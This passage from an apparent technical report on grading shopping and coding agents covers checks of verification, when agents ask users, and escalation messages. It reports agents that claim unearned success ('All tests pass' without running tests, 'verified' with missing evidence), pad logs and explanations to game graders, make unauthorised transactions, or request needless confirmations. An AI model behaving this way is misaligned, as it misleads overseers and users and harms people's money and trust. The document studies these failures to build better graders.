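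## How can a grader tell whether a verification step was genuine?

A reward for gathering evidence works only if the grader can recognise a real check, and an agent can easily produce something that only looks like one. Suppose an agent shopping for the television on wheels scrolls to the bottom of the fake ALDI store and sees a seal reading "Verified Secure Shop". It writes that it has verified the store, and then pays. The transcript contains an inspection, a conclusion and the word "verified", so a grader that looks for those would give the agent credit.

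A genuine verification step must pass five tests: the agent performed it, its source was independent of the page in doubt, it could have supported or contradicted the claim, the agent reported the result correctly, and the result was relevant to the decision.

| Test | The agent that reads the seal | Grading method |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | Passes, because the seal was on screen | Event log |
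| Independent source | Fails, because the fraudster put the seal there | Rules about who controls a source |
| Could have come out either way | Fails, because the fraudster can display the seal whatever the truth | The same check on honest and fake shops |
| Reported correctly | Fails, because the agent saw a picture and reported a verified store | Matching claims to the retrieved text |
| Bore on the decision | Passes if the agent would have left without the seal | Swapping the result in a copy of the shop |

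A language model can also judge any of the five from the transcript, with error rates that matter a great deal in training.

### Event logs and ritual checks

An event log shows what an agent did, regardless of what it wrote. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. A log would show that it never ran the tests, just as ScamWorld's logs show whether an agent opened a terms page.

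The log also has to show that the agent checked the right thing. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output, but it had never run the version it delivered. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by reading one shop's terms and then paying at another shop after a redirect. A grader should therefore compare the shop and payee that the agent checked with those at the checkout.

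Many graders ignore what an agent reads. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built a simulated phone and a grader that compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of expected actions. The grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. But it ignores reading so that agents can explore freely. A grader like this would reliably detect a payment but couldn't tell whether the agent had read the terms first, and even a log of page views would show only that the text had loaded.

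Agents also learn to pad the log with empty steps. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train coding agents with a reward for each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a fix. A language model judges whether the agent has met certain goals, including one that calls for repeated rounds of fixing and retesting. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

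Their remedy is a program with six rules. It penalises:

- the third identical command in a row
- commands that only wait or exit
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that do nothing except print
- turns before the last one in which the agent takes no action
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between

The rules can only subtract points, so an agent can't earn reward by obeying them. Where the step rewards apply, a step that breaks a rule scores −1 or less, even if the attempt succeeds.

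To test the rules, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without them. The model solved 56.0% of a set of real software issues after training with the rules and 49.4% after training without them. The model trained without the rules repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training and filled its attempts with printed messages and pointless reading. The repetition almost disappeared when the rules were used.

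An online shop would need slightly different rules. Reloading a page can be sensible because a price or delivery date may have changed, so the program should penalise a reload only if the content is the same and the agent had no reason to expect a change. An agent could also get around a rule against repetition by opening five different help pages and using none of them.

A developer who adds a rule should test it with new attempts, because replaying old ones can give false reassurance. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found this while repairing a coding benchmark in which agents could look up hidden answers. One repair blocked the recorded shortcut, but a readable copy of the protected material remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it.

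### Who controls the source?

Under the simplest source rule, a page counts as evidence only if somebody other than the shop controls it, so the seal doesn't count. In a simulated web, the developer can label every page with its owner, so a program can apply the rule exactly. Ownership is harder to establish on the real web. The fake ALDI store was the top sponsored result on Google, so if anything found through a search engine counted, the fraudster's advertisement would count too. A fraudster can also run a second site full of reviews.

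The rule is also too strict in one respect. The ScamWorld agent that discovered a hidden subscription found it in the seller's own terms. Reading them was a useful check, because a fraudster has little reason to invent a hidden charge. A better rule would accept a shop's own pages as evidence of a problem, or of facts such as the delivery fee. It would require an outside source for the claim that the shop is honest, because a fraudster has good reason to invent praise.

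Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MM-VeriAgent*, made credit for evidence depend on a source, though they use the word differently. Their agent examines posts that combine a picture and text, and "source" means where the deception lies: in false text, in an altered or generated picture, or in a mismatch between the two. The agent can call nine tools, including web search and detectors for generated images. It then gives a verdict, names the source and cites tool results as evidence. With the weights the researchers chose, the reward is

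$$R = 0.3\,V + 2\,S + 2\,S E + 0.3\,F$$

V is 1 if the verdict of real or fake is right, S is 1 if the source is right, and F is 1 if the answer has the correct format. E measures the evidence by dividing the number of items that appear in both the agent's list and a reference list by the number that appear in either. If the reference list has two items and the agent cites both plus two irrelevant ones, E is 0.5, so the agent can't get full credit by citing everything. Because S multiplies E, the agent gets no credit for evidence when it names the wrong source.

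When the researchers removed the evidence reward, accuracy at naming the source fell from 70.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy at telling real from fake fell from 83.2% to 77.1%. Rewarding evidence therefore helped, but it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the multiplication, because they didn't report a version that added the evidence score separately.

A shopping version could require the agent to name what is wrong with a shop, such as a private payee or an impersonated brand. An agent that left the ALDI store because the seal looked blurry would get credit for leaving but none for its evidence. Multiplying the results of the five tests also makes sense, because the agent that trusts the seal would then score zero, whereas it could score two out of five if the grader gave one point for each test. However, almost every attempt would score zero early in training, so GRPO would have no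 differences to learn from.

### Could the result have been different?

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes an instruction for coding agents to run what they changed, because rereading the code and finding no errors "isn't evidence". A check is informative only if its result would probably differ if the claim were false.

The developer of simulated shops can measure how informative a check is with paired tasks, which are nearly identical except that one shop is honest and the other is a scam. The program performs the same check on many pairs and counts the results. In the running example, 90% of scam shops and 5% of honest shops name a private payee in their terms, so finding a private payee is strong evidence of fraud. If 95% of both kinds of shop display a seal, reading it leaves the chance of a scam unchanged at 20%.

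This method depends on how realistic the shops are. In ScamWorld, some fake trust signals appear only on scam sites, so reading a seal would look like an excellent check.

Some checks can report a failure but still miss too many errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands. They located the point where each agent first had a complete solution, replayed the attempt up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the official tests to compare the results with the agent's own check.

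The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time, so a grader that counted checks would have given them almost full marks. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions. Solutions were wrong 93% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when it reported none.

A grader has to know how a check performs across many shops to tell whether it was genuine. A single attempt isn't enough, because a weak check and a strong one may return the same clean result.

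### Matching the report to the evidence

Luo, Luu and colleagues also audited 3,810 attempts that had passed benchmarks of coding, tool use and other tasks, to find passes that the agents hadn't earned. In one attempt that received full credit, the agent needed to confirm an artwork's place in an online list. It fetched the article but received only part of the introduction and none of the list entries. It then stated that the work was number 17, that the article said so directly, and "I've got everything verified now". It also gave a gallery number that wasn't in the retrieved text.

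A grader that checked only the event log would also have passed this agent, because the agent requested the right page. Comparing the agent's claims with the text it received reveals the problem.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a way to automate the comparison. Every claim must include a pointer to its source, and the system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. A program compares exact values, such as amounts of money, with the stored record. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call is given only the claim and the cited content, so the rest of the agent's confident account can't influence it. At the fake store, "the page displays a seal with the word Verified" would pass, but "an outside company has verified this store" would fail.

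In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also built a detector that splits a report into claims and compares each one with the log, guided by a list of typical errors. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The difference suggests that a grader does better with specific questions, such as which page supports a given sentence, than with a general request to look for dishonesty.

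*AgentSWE* suggests that graders should check claims of success first. All nine unsupported reports it found claimed the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A shopping agent's "I have verified the store" therefore probably deserves more scrutiny than its "I couldn't find out who runs this store".

The method's main weakness is that a report can perfectly match a misleading text. If a fake store's history page gives a founding date of 1913, an agent that repeats the date has reported its source correctly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared two versions of tool responses, one of which left out disclosures about what the tool had done. Agents overclaimed more often when the disclosures were missing. Model graders that saw the same incomplete response often misjudged those claims, and reversed most of their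 judgments after seeing the fuller version. Matching therefore needs to be combined with a rule about sources.

### Swapping the result

To find out whether a result affected the decision, a developer can copy the simulated shop right after the agent makes its check, change the result in one copy, and let the agent continue from both. For example, the terms could name a private payee in one copy and a registered company in the other. Because agents act partly at random, the developer needs several continuations from each copy. If the agent pays in nine out of ten continuations from both copies, the result made little difference. If it pays in nine out of ten with the company but only one out of ten with the private payee, the result clearly affected the decision.

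This method would catch the agents in ScamWorld that mentioned a specific risk and paid anyway, which a grader might otherwise mistake for careful shoppers. But it measures only whether the result influenced the agent, and worthless evidence can influence an agent too. For example, a trust seal passes this test if the agent would have left the site had the seal been missing.

Swapping also takes a lot of compute, since ten continuations from each copy mean twenty partial attempts for every check. The developer has to change every page that mentions the fact, or the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the result. And when an agent has already found two reasons to leave, either of which would be enough, swapping one doesn't change what it does. Replaying attempts for grading is feasible, though. The grader in *VeriCUA* (2026) uses a fresh re-execution of each attempt to judge success,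 but it doesn't swap results.

A check that finds no problem often confirms that the agent's original plan was right, so it would be a mistake to reward checks only when the agent changes its plan.

Suppose the chance of a scam is 5%, so an agent that can't check should buy. With the payoffs and the check from the running example, buying immediately is worth 0.50 points and checking first is worth 0.76. Out of 100 such shops, the check flags about nine, and the agent buys from the other 91 as planned. A grader that rewarded only changed plans would give no reward for those 91 checks, even though checking first is the better policy. About half of the nine flagged shops are honest, so about half of the rewards would go to false alarms. This grader would also give the agent a reason to find excuses for leaving.

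A verification step was genuine if a different result would have changed the agent's decision. Suppose an agent finds a registered company in the terms and buys as planned. It passes if it would have left on finding a private payee. A grader can test this by swapping the company for a private payee and seeing whether the agent still buys.

### When the grader is slightly wrong

All these methods make mistakes, and we usually can't measure how those mistakes affect training because we have no perfect grader for comparison. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that does have one. A model must explain why an access policy allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set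 of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if any feature is removed from the set.

The program can therefore compute whether a cited feature bears on the decision. The reward combines two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall, R, is how much of a minimal reason the explanation covers, using the reason it covers best. Leaving aside penalties for length and for naming the wrong decision, the reward is

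$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If one set of three features determines the decision, an explanation that cites only those three gets a score of 1. An explanation that also cites five other features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so its score is 0.55.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model using this exact grader and seven kinds of flawed grader, and measured the result with the exact grader. The model scored 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two scores for one grader, they come from separate runs.

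| Grader used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Language model that reads which features the explanation cites | 0.87 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Can't distinguish similar features | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 |
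| Looks only at whether the decision is right | 0.71 |
| Rewards recall without precision | 0.69 |
| Rewards any set of features that is sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |

The last grader accepts any explanation that includes enough information to determine the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In the two runs, the number of features it cited rose from between five and six to between seven and nine. In the first run, the flawed grader gave the final model 0.94 when its true score was 0.67. A shopping agent could also pad its explanation by listing the seal, the reviews, the address, the terms and the returns policy in case one of them matters.

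The grader that scored only the decision failed for another reason. The model soon got nearly every decision right, so all the explanations in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Several inaccurate graders did little harm because the training method, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group, and the graders still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Agarwal and colleagues' pairwise judge made a more serious kind of error when it ranked a refusal above answers to a harmless request.

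Before training, a developer can test whether a grader ranks worse answers above better ones, which costs far less than a failed training run. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each grader ranked the worse of two higher. The grader that scored only decisions did so half the time, the one that rewarded sufficiency 21% of the time, and the language-model grader 9% of the time. For a shopping agent, the developer could write separate transcripts containing a genuine check, a ritual check and a trust seal, and see which the grader ranks highest.

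The size of the damage is uncertain. In the original experiments, the sufficiency grader lowered the score by 0.22 compared with the exact one. Every one of ten repetitions with different software, models and settings also showed a drop, but only of between 0.02 and 0.10, and some of these were too small to be conclusive. The researchers also tested only one language model as a grader, in a single run. Their models explained a policy's decision, while a shopping agent has to make its own.

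### How accurate are model judges?

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement in *OSReward*. They collected 1,019 attempts at computer tasks, some on live websites, and three people labelled each one. An attempt counted as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or verified its answer through the environment, even if the answer was correct. Then 27 models judged the attempts from the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions.

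The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict on 89.7% of attempts. On 284 hard cases, most of which had divided the human annotators, it matched 69.7%, and the average judge matched 52%. About 70% of those attempts were failures, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have done as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models may do better, but the kinds of mistakes these judges made are still informative.

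Judges accepted failed attempts three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and about twice as often even among the strongest judges. They also relied heavily on the agent's text. Removing it changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%, about as many as running the same judge again. Judges are therefore likely to believe an agent that confidently writes "verified". Combining the three best judges by majority vote added only about a point because they often made the same mistakes.

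Removing the agent's reasoning while keeping its actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, a loss that may be worth accepting when grading checks. One judge could decide whether the check was sound after seeing only the actions and pages. Another could compare the agent's account of the check with the pages.

Judges do better when the developer tells them what to look for. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers agreed with people on 48 of 50 web-agent results. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that scored phone agents against written criteria was too lenient 79 times and too strict 69 times, so the bias almost disappeared. The developer of a simulated shop can help in a similar way by telling the judge where the decisive evidence is. But the judge should still assess the agent on what the agent had seen at the time.

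Judging how an agent worked is harder than judging whether it succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured both for web agents. Their judge writes its criteria before it sees the attempt, because models that wrote and scored criteria at the same time tailored them to what the agent had done. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also scores the attempt with and without the screenshots to find claims they don't support.

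| | First set (140 attempts) | Second set (106 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outcomes accepted | 1% | 8% |
| Successful outcomes rejected | 32% | 31% |
| Poor processes accepted | 4% | 20% |
| Good processes rejected | 24% | 29% |

An older judge, WebJudge, accepted 22% and 40% of the failed outcomes. People agreed less about process than about outcomes. When annotators saw the new judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably missed some failures, although a persuasive explanation could also have swayed them.

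Even a fairly accurate judge can mostly reward empty checks if genuine ones are rare. Suppose 5 attempts in 100 contain a genuine check, roughly how often ScamWorld's agents opened a terms page or something similar. With the error rates for process in the second set, a judge would credit about 4 of those 5 attempts, along with 19 of the 95 that contain no genuine check. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the related point that agreement with people doesn't reveal what a judge misses.

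Checking the event log first can prevent most of these mistakes with little computation. If 90 of the 95 attempts never opened a relevant page, a program can deny them credit before they reach the judge. At the same error rate, the judge would wrongly credit only one of the remaining five, though those would probably be harder to judge.

A grader should withhold credit when it is unsure whether a check was genuine. In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, graders that scored explanations too high did roughly two to three times as much damage as those that scored them too low, for the same amount of ranking error. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that occasionally missing a genuine check is safer than rewarding a trust seal.

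## How can training teach an agent when to ask the user?

A shopping agent may need to ask the user for information it can't find on web pages, such as which size of T-shirt they want. It may also need to ask because the decision belongs to the user, even when the agent has all the facts. These two reasons for asking need different training.

vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones and has a separate action for each. With "clarify", the agent fills a gap in the request. If it can't tell which of several things the user meant, it puts everything that is missing into one question and resumes the task after the reply. With "call_user", it hands over a decision whose consequences it isn't entitled to accept for the user, such as a payment or a deletion. It stops at the critical screen, gives back control and supplies the information the user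 needs to decide.

The agent should take the first action when a user requests a T-shirt without giving a size, and the second when a delivery fee is payable to a private person, even if the request was clear.

vivo AI Lab taught the timing of both actions with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates verified examples. The reinforcement learning that followed had no separate reward for asking. Half of the reward for an attempt is the share of the necessary sub-goals that the agent reached, and the other half is the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps. An agent that reaches all eight necessary sub-goals in ten steps scores 0.90, and one needless question lowers this to about 0.86. A language model judges what was necessary, so it also decides whether a question was worth a step. A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model helps preserve the boundaries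 that the examples taught.

In the lab's own test, an agent fails if it continues past a decision involving money or private data without asking the user, even if it completes the task. Close to 40% of the 150 tasks require the agent to stop and ask. BlueLM-GUI succeeded on 87.4% of all tasks, but this figure includes tasks that don't require asking, so it doesn't show how often the agent stopped when it should have.

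### Rewarding questions whose answers help

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained models to fill gaps in requests. Their method, CIGAsk, has one reward for asking useful questions and another for asking at the right time. They tested it on question answering, mainly with PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts.

In one example, a user asked for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward", and the table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context. The user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

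To measure how much a reply helped, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning. It calculates how probable the copy finds the correct answer given the whole conversation, then repeats the calculation with the user's reply deleted. The difference between the logarithms is the counterfactual information gain:

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t)$$

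Here y* is the correct answer, h_t is the conversation so far, and u_t is the user's latest reply. Suppose the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the question that prompted the reply earns about 0.42. A question that only makes the user repeat the request earns about zero.

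Unlike IGPO, CIGAsk gives little reward for lucky guesses, because the agent's question appears in both versions of the conversation and only the reply differs.

This reward can't teach the agent to start asking, because an attempt without a question has no reply to measure. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus at the end of each attempt, based on whether the request is labeled ambiguous or clear.

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
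|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so only the difference within each row matters. Asking gains 0.6 points on an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 on a clear one. The bonus therefore encourages necessary questions more strongly than it discourages needless ones, although dividing by the standard deviation removes some of that difference.

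CIGAsk normalises the two kinds of reward separately. It adds the bonus to the score for the final answer, compares the totals across a group of five attempts, and applies each result to the whole attempt. It compares each question's information gain only with those of other questions in the group, and applies the result only to that question. The information gain therefore mostly trains the agent in what to ask, while the bonus trains it in when to ask.

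Li and colleagues tested this by removing one part at a time. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Version | F1 | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| No bonus for timing | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
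| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Gain scored by the model in training | 0.607 | 23% | 10% |

The scoring model is frozen because otherwise the reward for the same reply drifts during training. The version in the last row, which has no fixed scorer, did worse than the one without any information gain. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small gap between the second and third rows is weak evidence of a real difference.

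The bonus also improved the questions. Without it, about twice as many failed, usually because the model answered its own question or restated the request instead of asking anything.

Prompts were a poor substitute for training. A prompt that made the untrained model ask every time gave an F1 of 0.177. When another prompt let the model choose, it asked questions on 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised F1 to 0.581, but the fine-tuned model never asked questions.

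Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so even a 26% rate of needless questions on clear requests adds up. In 100 requests, the trained model would ask about 22 needless questions and 14 necessary ones. When the same training started from Gemma-2-9B, the model asked questions on 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones, so most of its questions were necessary. A developer should therefore measure needless questions again after changing the model, even if the rewards stay the same.

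The bonus requires a label for every request. In a simulated shop, the developer can easily provide these labels by writing paired tasks that differ only in whether the user mentions a size.

### Judging the question or the reply

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses two rewards to train a model to ask questions. For the first, a language model judges whether each question is relevant, clear and specific, follows from the conversation, and helps with the task. The second checks that the model being trained marks its reasoning and its question correctly. Neither reward depends on the user's reply or on whether the task succeeds.

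The trained model still completed more tasks. In simulated conversations about bookings, its success rate rose from 25.6% before training to 46.2% after, and the conversations didn't become longer. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 had a success rate of 44.1%.

But a question can be relevant, clear and specific without being useful. If an agent shopping at a fake store asks "Would you like to pay by card or bank transfer?", neither answer makes the purchase safe.

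In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared a judge's score with information gain. They used τ-Bench, a simulation in which an agent uses software tools to handle customer service requests for a retailer and an airline. They added a small second model, the clarifier, which reads the result of each tool call and decides whether to ask the user a question.

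The clarifier's reward is how much the reply raises the average log-probability per token of the user's true goal. Staying silent gets zero reward, so a question gets a positive reward only if the reply makes the goal more probable. The model being trained scores its own questions, unlike in CIGAsk.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
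| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's score | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Both clarifiers were trained only on retail tasks, where they did equally well. On the 50 airline tasks, the one trained on a judge's score solved about five fewer per run than the one trained on information gain. With so few tasks, that difference is suggestive at best. Better evidence for information gain comes from pairing the clarifier trained on it with five different agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task.

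When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, the agent's success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra conversation distracts the agent from the task. Their reward also doesn't account for the user's time, so a shopping agent would need an added penalty for each question.

### Decisions the agent may not take alone

In all three studies, the requests were unclear and the user knew what was missing. But the user may be entitled to make a decision even when the answer is easy to predict. If users approve a certain kind of payment 98% of the time, their reply carries about 0.1 units of information on average on the logarithmic scale used above, compared with 0.69 if they approved it half the time. A reward for information would therefore give the agent little reason to ask before making payments that users almost always approve.

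Developers teach models rules about which actions need approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to follow a confirmation policy, written instructions that state when it must pause, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI trained its previous models the same way. Because the policy is given as instructions, a developer can change it without retraining the model.

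The models usually follow such rules in clear cases. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its browser agent Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases that required it, up from 92% with the previous model, and in all of those involving financial transactions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), three models scored 98% to 100% on confirming financial transactions and 93% to 94% on confirming actions in general.

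Models did worse on harder tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built workplace tasks that had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but that the model could still complete safely. The table shows how often models made unauthorised transactions.

| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
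| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on the simpler test of financial transactions, but still made unauthorised ones in 7.4% of these tasks with the policy in its instructions. One likely reason is that a model given the rule can still treat a transaction as authorised when it isn't, like the agents in ScamWorld that took the user's request as approval for a private payee. The policy made a large difference to the older models and a smaller one to GPT-6 Astra, which already made few unauthorised transactions without it. The policy didn't reduce GPT-6 Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

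Microsoft trains its web agents to stop and ask the user at "critical points". *Fara-1.5* (2026) lists three kinds: the task requires information the user hasn't given, the task is ambiguous, or the next action is irreversible and the user hasn't authorised it.

*Fara-7B* (2025), about an earlier version, includes a test of 23 tasks, such as buying an air fryer oven or booking a place to stay. In one demonstration, the agent searched for a hotel, chose the dates, and stopped at a form for personal details. In another, it filled in a restaurant reservation but didn't click the reserve button.

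A test like this is too small to show that an agent is reliable. Even an agent that stopped correctly in all 23 tasks could have a true failure rate of about 12%. An agent that stopped on every page would also pass, unless the test included tasks where the user had already given the details and authorised the booking.

There is less evidence about asking when a page looks suspicious. *VeriOS* (2025) introduced a test of 622 screenshots from phones, computers, tablets and websites. About 60% show situations labelled untrustworthy, and annotators wrote what the agent should ask in each of these. In *ColorAgent*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent for such situations by using each screenshot twice. In one version the agent must decide whether to ask, and in the other it already has the user's reply and must act on it.

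The trained agent chose the right action on 69.0% of the test's steps, compared with 49.7% for UI-TARS-7B, an agent without this training. The second version of each screenshot matters because asking a good question doesn't protect anyone if the agent ignores the answer. But a test on single screenshots can't show whether the agent should have looked for more evidence before asking.

### What the simulated user should know

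If the developer tells the user simulator which shops are scams, the agent will learn to ask the user about every doubt. In the running example, a user who always recognises a scam makes asking worth 0.50 points per shop, even after the 0.3 deducted for the interruption. Checking first is worth 0.48, so the agent would learn to ask "Is this shop genuine?" instead of reading the terms. With the more realistic user, who approves one scam in five, asking is worth only 0.12.

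Li and colleagues avoided a similar problem in question answering by telling the simulator what the user meant, but not the answer. The simulator had to reveal only the detail the agent asked about and push back on vague questions. Deng and colleagues also used a strict simulator, because one that reveals the user's goal in response to any question would reward the agent for asking generic ones.

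For a shopping agent, the simulator should have access to the user's size, budget and preferences. Its judgments of the shop should be based only on what the agent tells it and what an ordinary buyer would know.

A simulator can also be too unreliable for training. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the small model Qwen2.5-3B as the user, the trained agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%, and F1 fell to 0.677. The small model often contradicted the intention it had been given. In one case the user wanted administrative expenses, but the simulator answered "research and development". In a check of eight cases, it replied correctly in one, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B replied correctly in all eight. Training with the 7B model gave nearly the same results as training with GPT-4o.

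Training with such a weak simulator teaches the agent to avoid questions that real users could have answered.

Real users also get tired of questions and may approve requests out of habit. Requiring confirmation before every purchase makes this more likely. If one purchase in 200 is fraudulent, the user sees 199 routine requests for each fraudulent one. OpenAI's scores measure whether the model asks, not whether users read the request before approving it.

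Habitual approval can make asking worthless. If the user still approves 98% of honest shops, asking in the running example is worth

$$0.48 - 1.8a$$

where a is the share of scams the user approves. Asking is better than walking away only if the user approves fewer than about 27% of scams. If the user approves 98% of scams too, asking is worth −1.28, which is worse than buying without asking, because the question costs time and almost never changes the decision.

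A fake store can also fool the user, just as hidden fees and preselected add-ons often fooled people in *DECEPTICON*. The store's trust seals may convince the user more than they convince the agent.

A developer could build these weaknesses into the simulator. For example, the chance that it approves a scam could rise from 20% at the first question to 50% at the fifth. The same question would then be worth 0.12 points the first time and −0.42 the fifth time, giving the agent a reason to save its questions for decisions that matter. The developer would need to measure real users' approval rates, because made-up rates would train the agent for users who don't behave like real ones.

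Developers also receive complaints about agents that ask too often. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and suggests prompts to reduce needless pauses. Under one of these prompts, the model doesn't need permission for anything the task strongly implies, and shouldn't add warnings or requests for approval "due to hypothetical risk". This may suit a programmer who wants the work finished, but in a shopping agent it could suppress a warning about a private payee. After finding that GPT-5.1 Thinking requested unnecessary confirmations, OpenAI also included this among the deceptive behaviours it tests for.

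### What a good escalation message contains

A tired user who is asked only "Do you want to continue?" has nothing to judge. OpenAI's guide recommends that the agent first finish the work it is authorised to do, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". For a purchase, that would be a basket showing the final price, the delivery date and the payee.

At a suspicious shop, the agent has to ask the user before it enters any personal details, as Fara-7B did when it stopped at the hotel's form.

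A useful message about the fake ALDI store could contain the following parts, most of which a program can check. The fee is invented.

| Part of the message | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| The action that needs approval | Pay a 30-dollar delivery fee by bank transfer to a private person | Compare the amount and payee with the checkout page |
| The evidence and where it comes from | The shop uses ALDI's name, but ALDI's own website doesn't list this television | Match each claim to the pages the agent opened |
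| What the agent doesn't know | Who runs the shop | Look for claimed checks that are missing from the event log |
| What could go wrong | A bank transfer is hard to recover | Compare with a list of payment methods and their protections |
| The choices | Cancel, or look for the television elsewhere | Confirm that the agent can carry out each choice, and that one of them is to stop |

The agent's message to the user should ask for one decision and be short enough to read on a phone. Listing every minor oddity would make the important one harder to find.

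The facts in the agent's message should help the user decide, as well as be correct. To measure whether they help, a developer can adapt CIGAsk's comparison by showing the message to one copy of the simulated user and a bare "Continue with payment?" to another, then comparing their decisions over many shops. Suppose the user approves 60% of scams after the bare question and 20% after the message. If decisions about honest shops stay the same, the average result improves from −0.60 to 0.12 points, so the message adds 0.72 points.

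The comparison must include honest shops, or the agent will learn to write alarming messages about every shop. If a message cuts approvals to 20% for scams but also to 50% for honest shops, asking is worth −0.26, and leaving would have been better.

The reward should depend on whether the user made the right decision, not on whether the user said yes. An agent that earns points for completed purchases has a reason to describe a fee as a routine charge, because this wording gets more approvals. Any false or misleading statement in the agent's message to the user should therefore reduce the score to zero.

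Finally, the grader should compare what the agent does next with the user's reply. If the user approves a fee of 30 dollars but the fee at checkout is 60, the approval doesn't cover it, and the agent has to ask again.

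## When is abandoning a checkout warranted, and how is that graded?

An agent should abandon a checkout when the evidence it has seen makes paying too risky, and neither changing the order nor asking the user would help. A grader has to check both whether the agent paid and, if it left, why, because an agent that leaves a fake store for no good reason will probably leave legitimate ones too.

Stopping halfway can also leave the user worse off than before. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the old flight before pointing out the contradiction, by which time stopping no longer protected the user.

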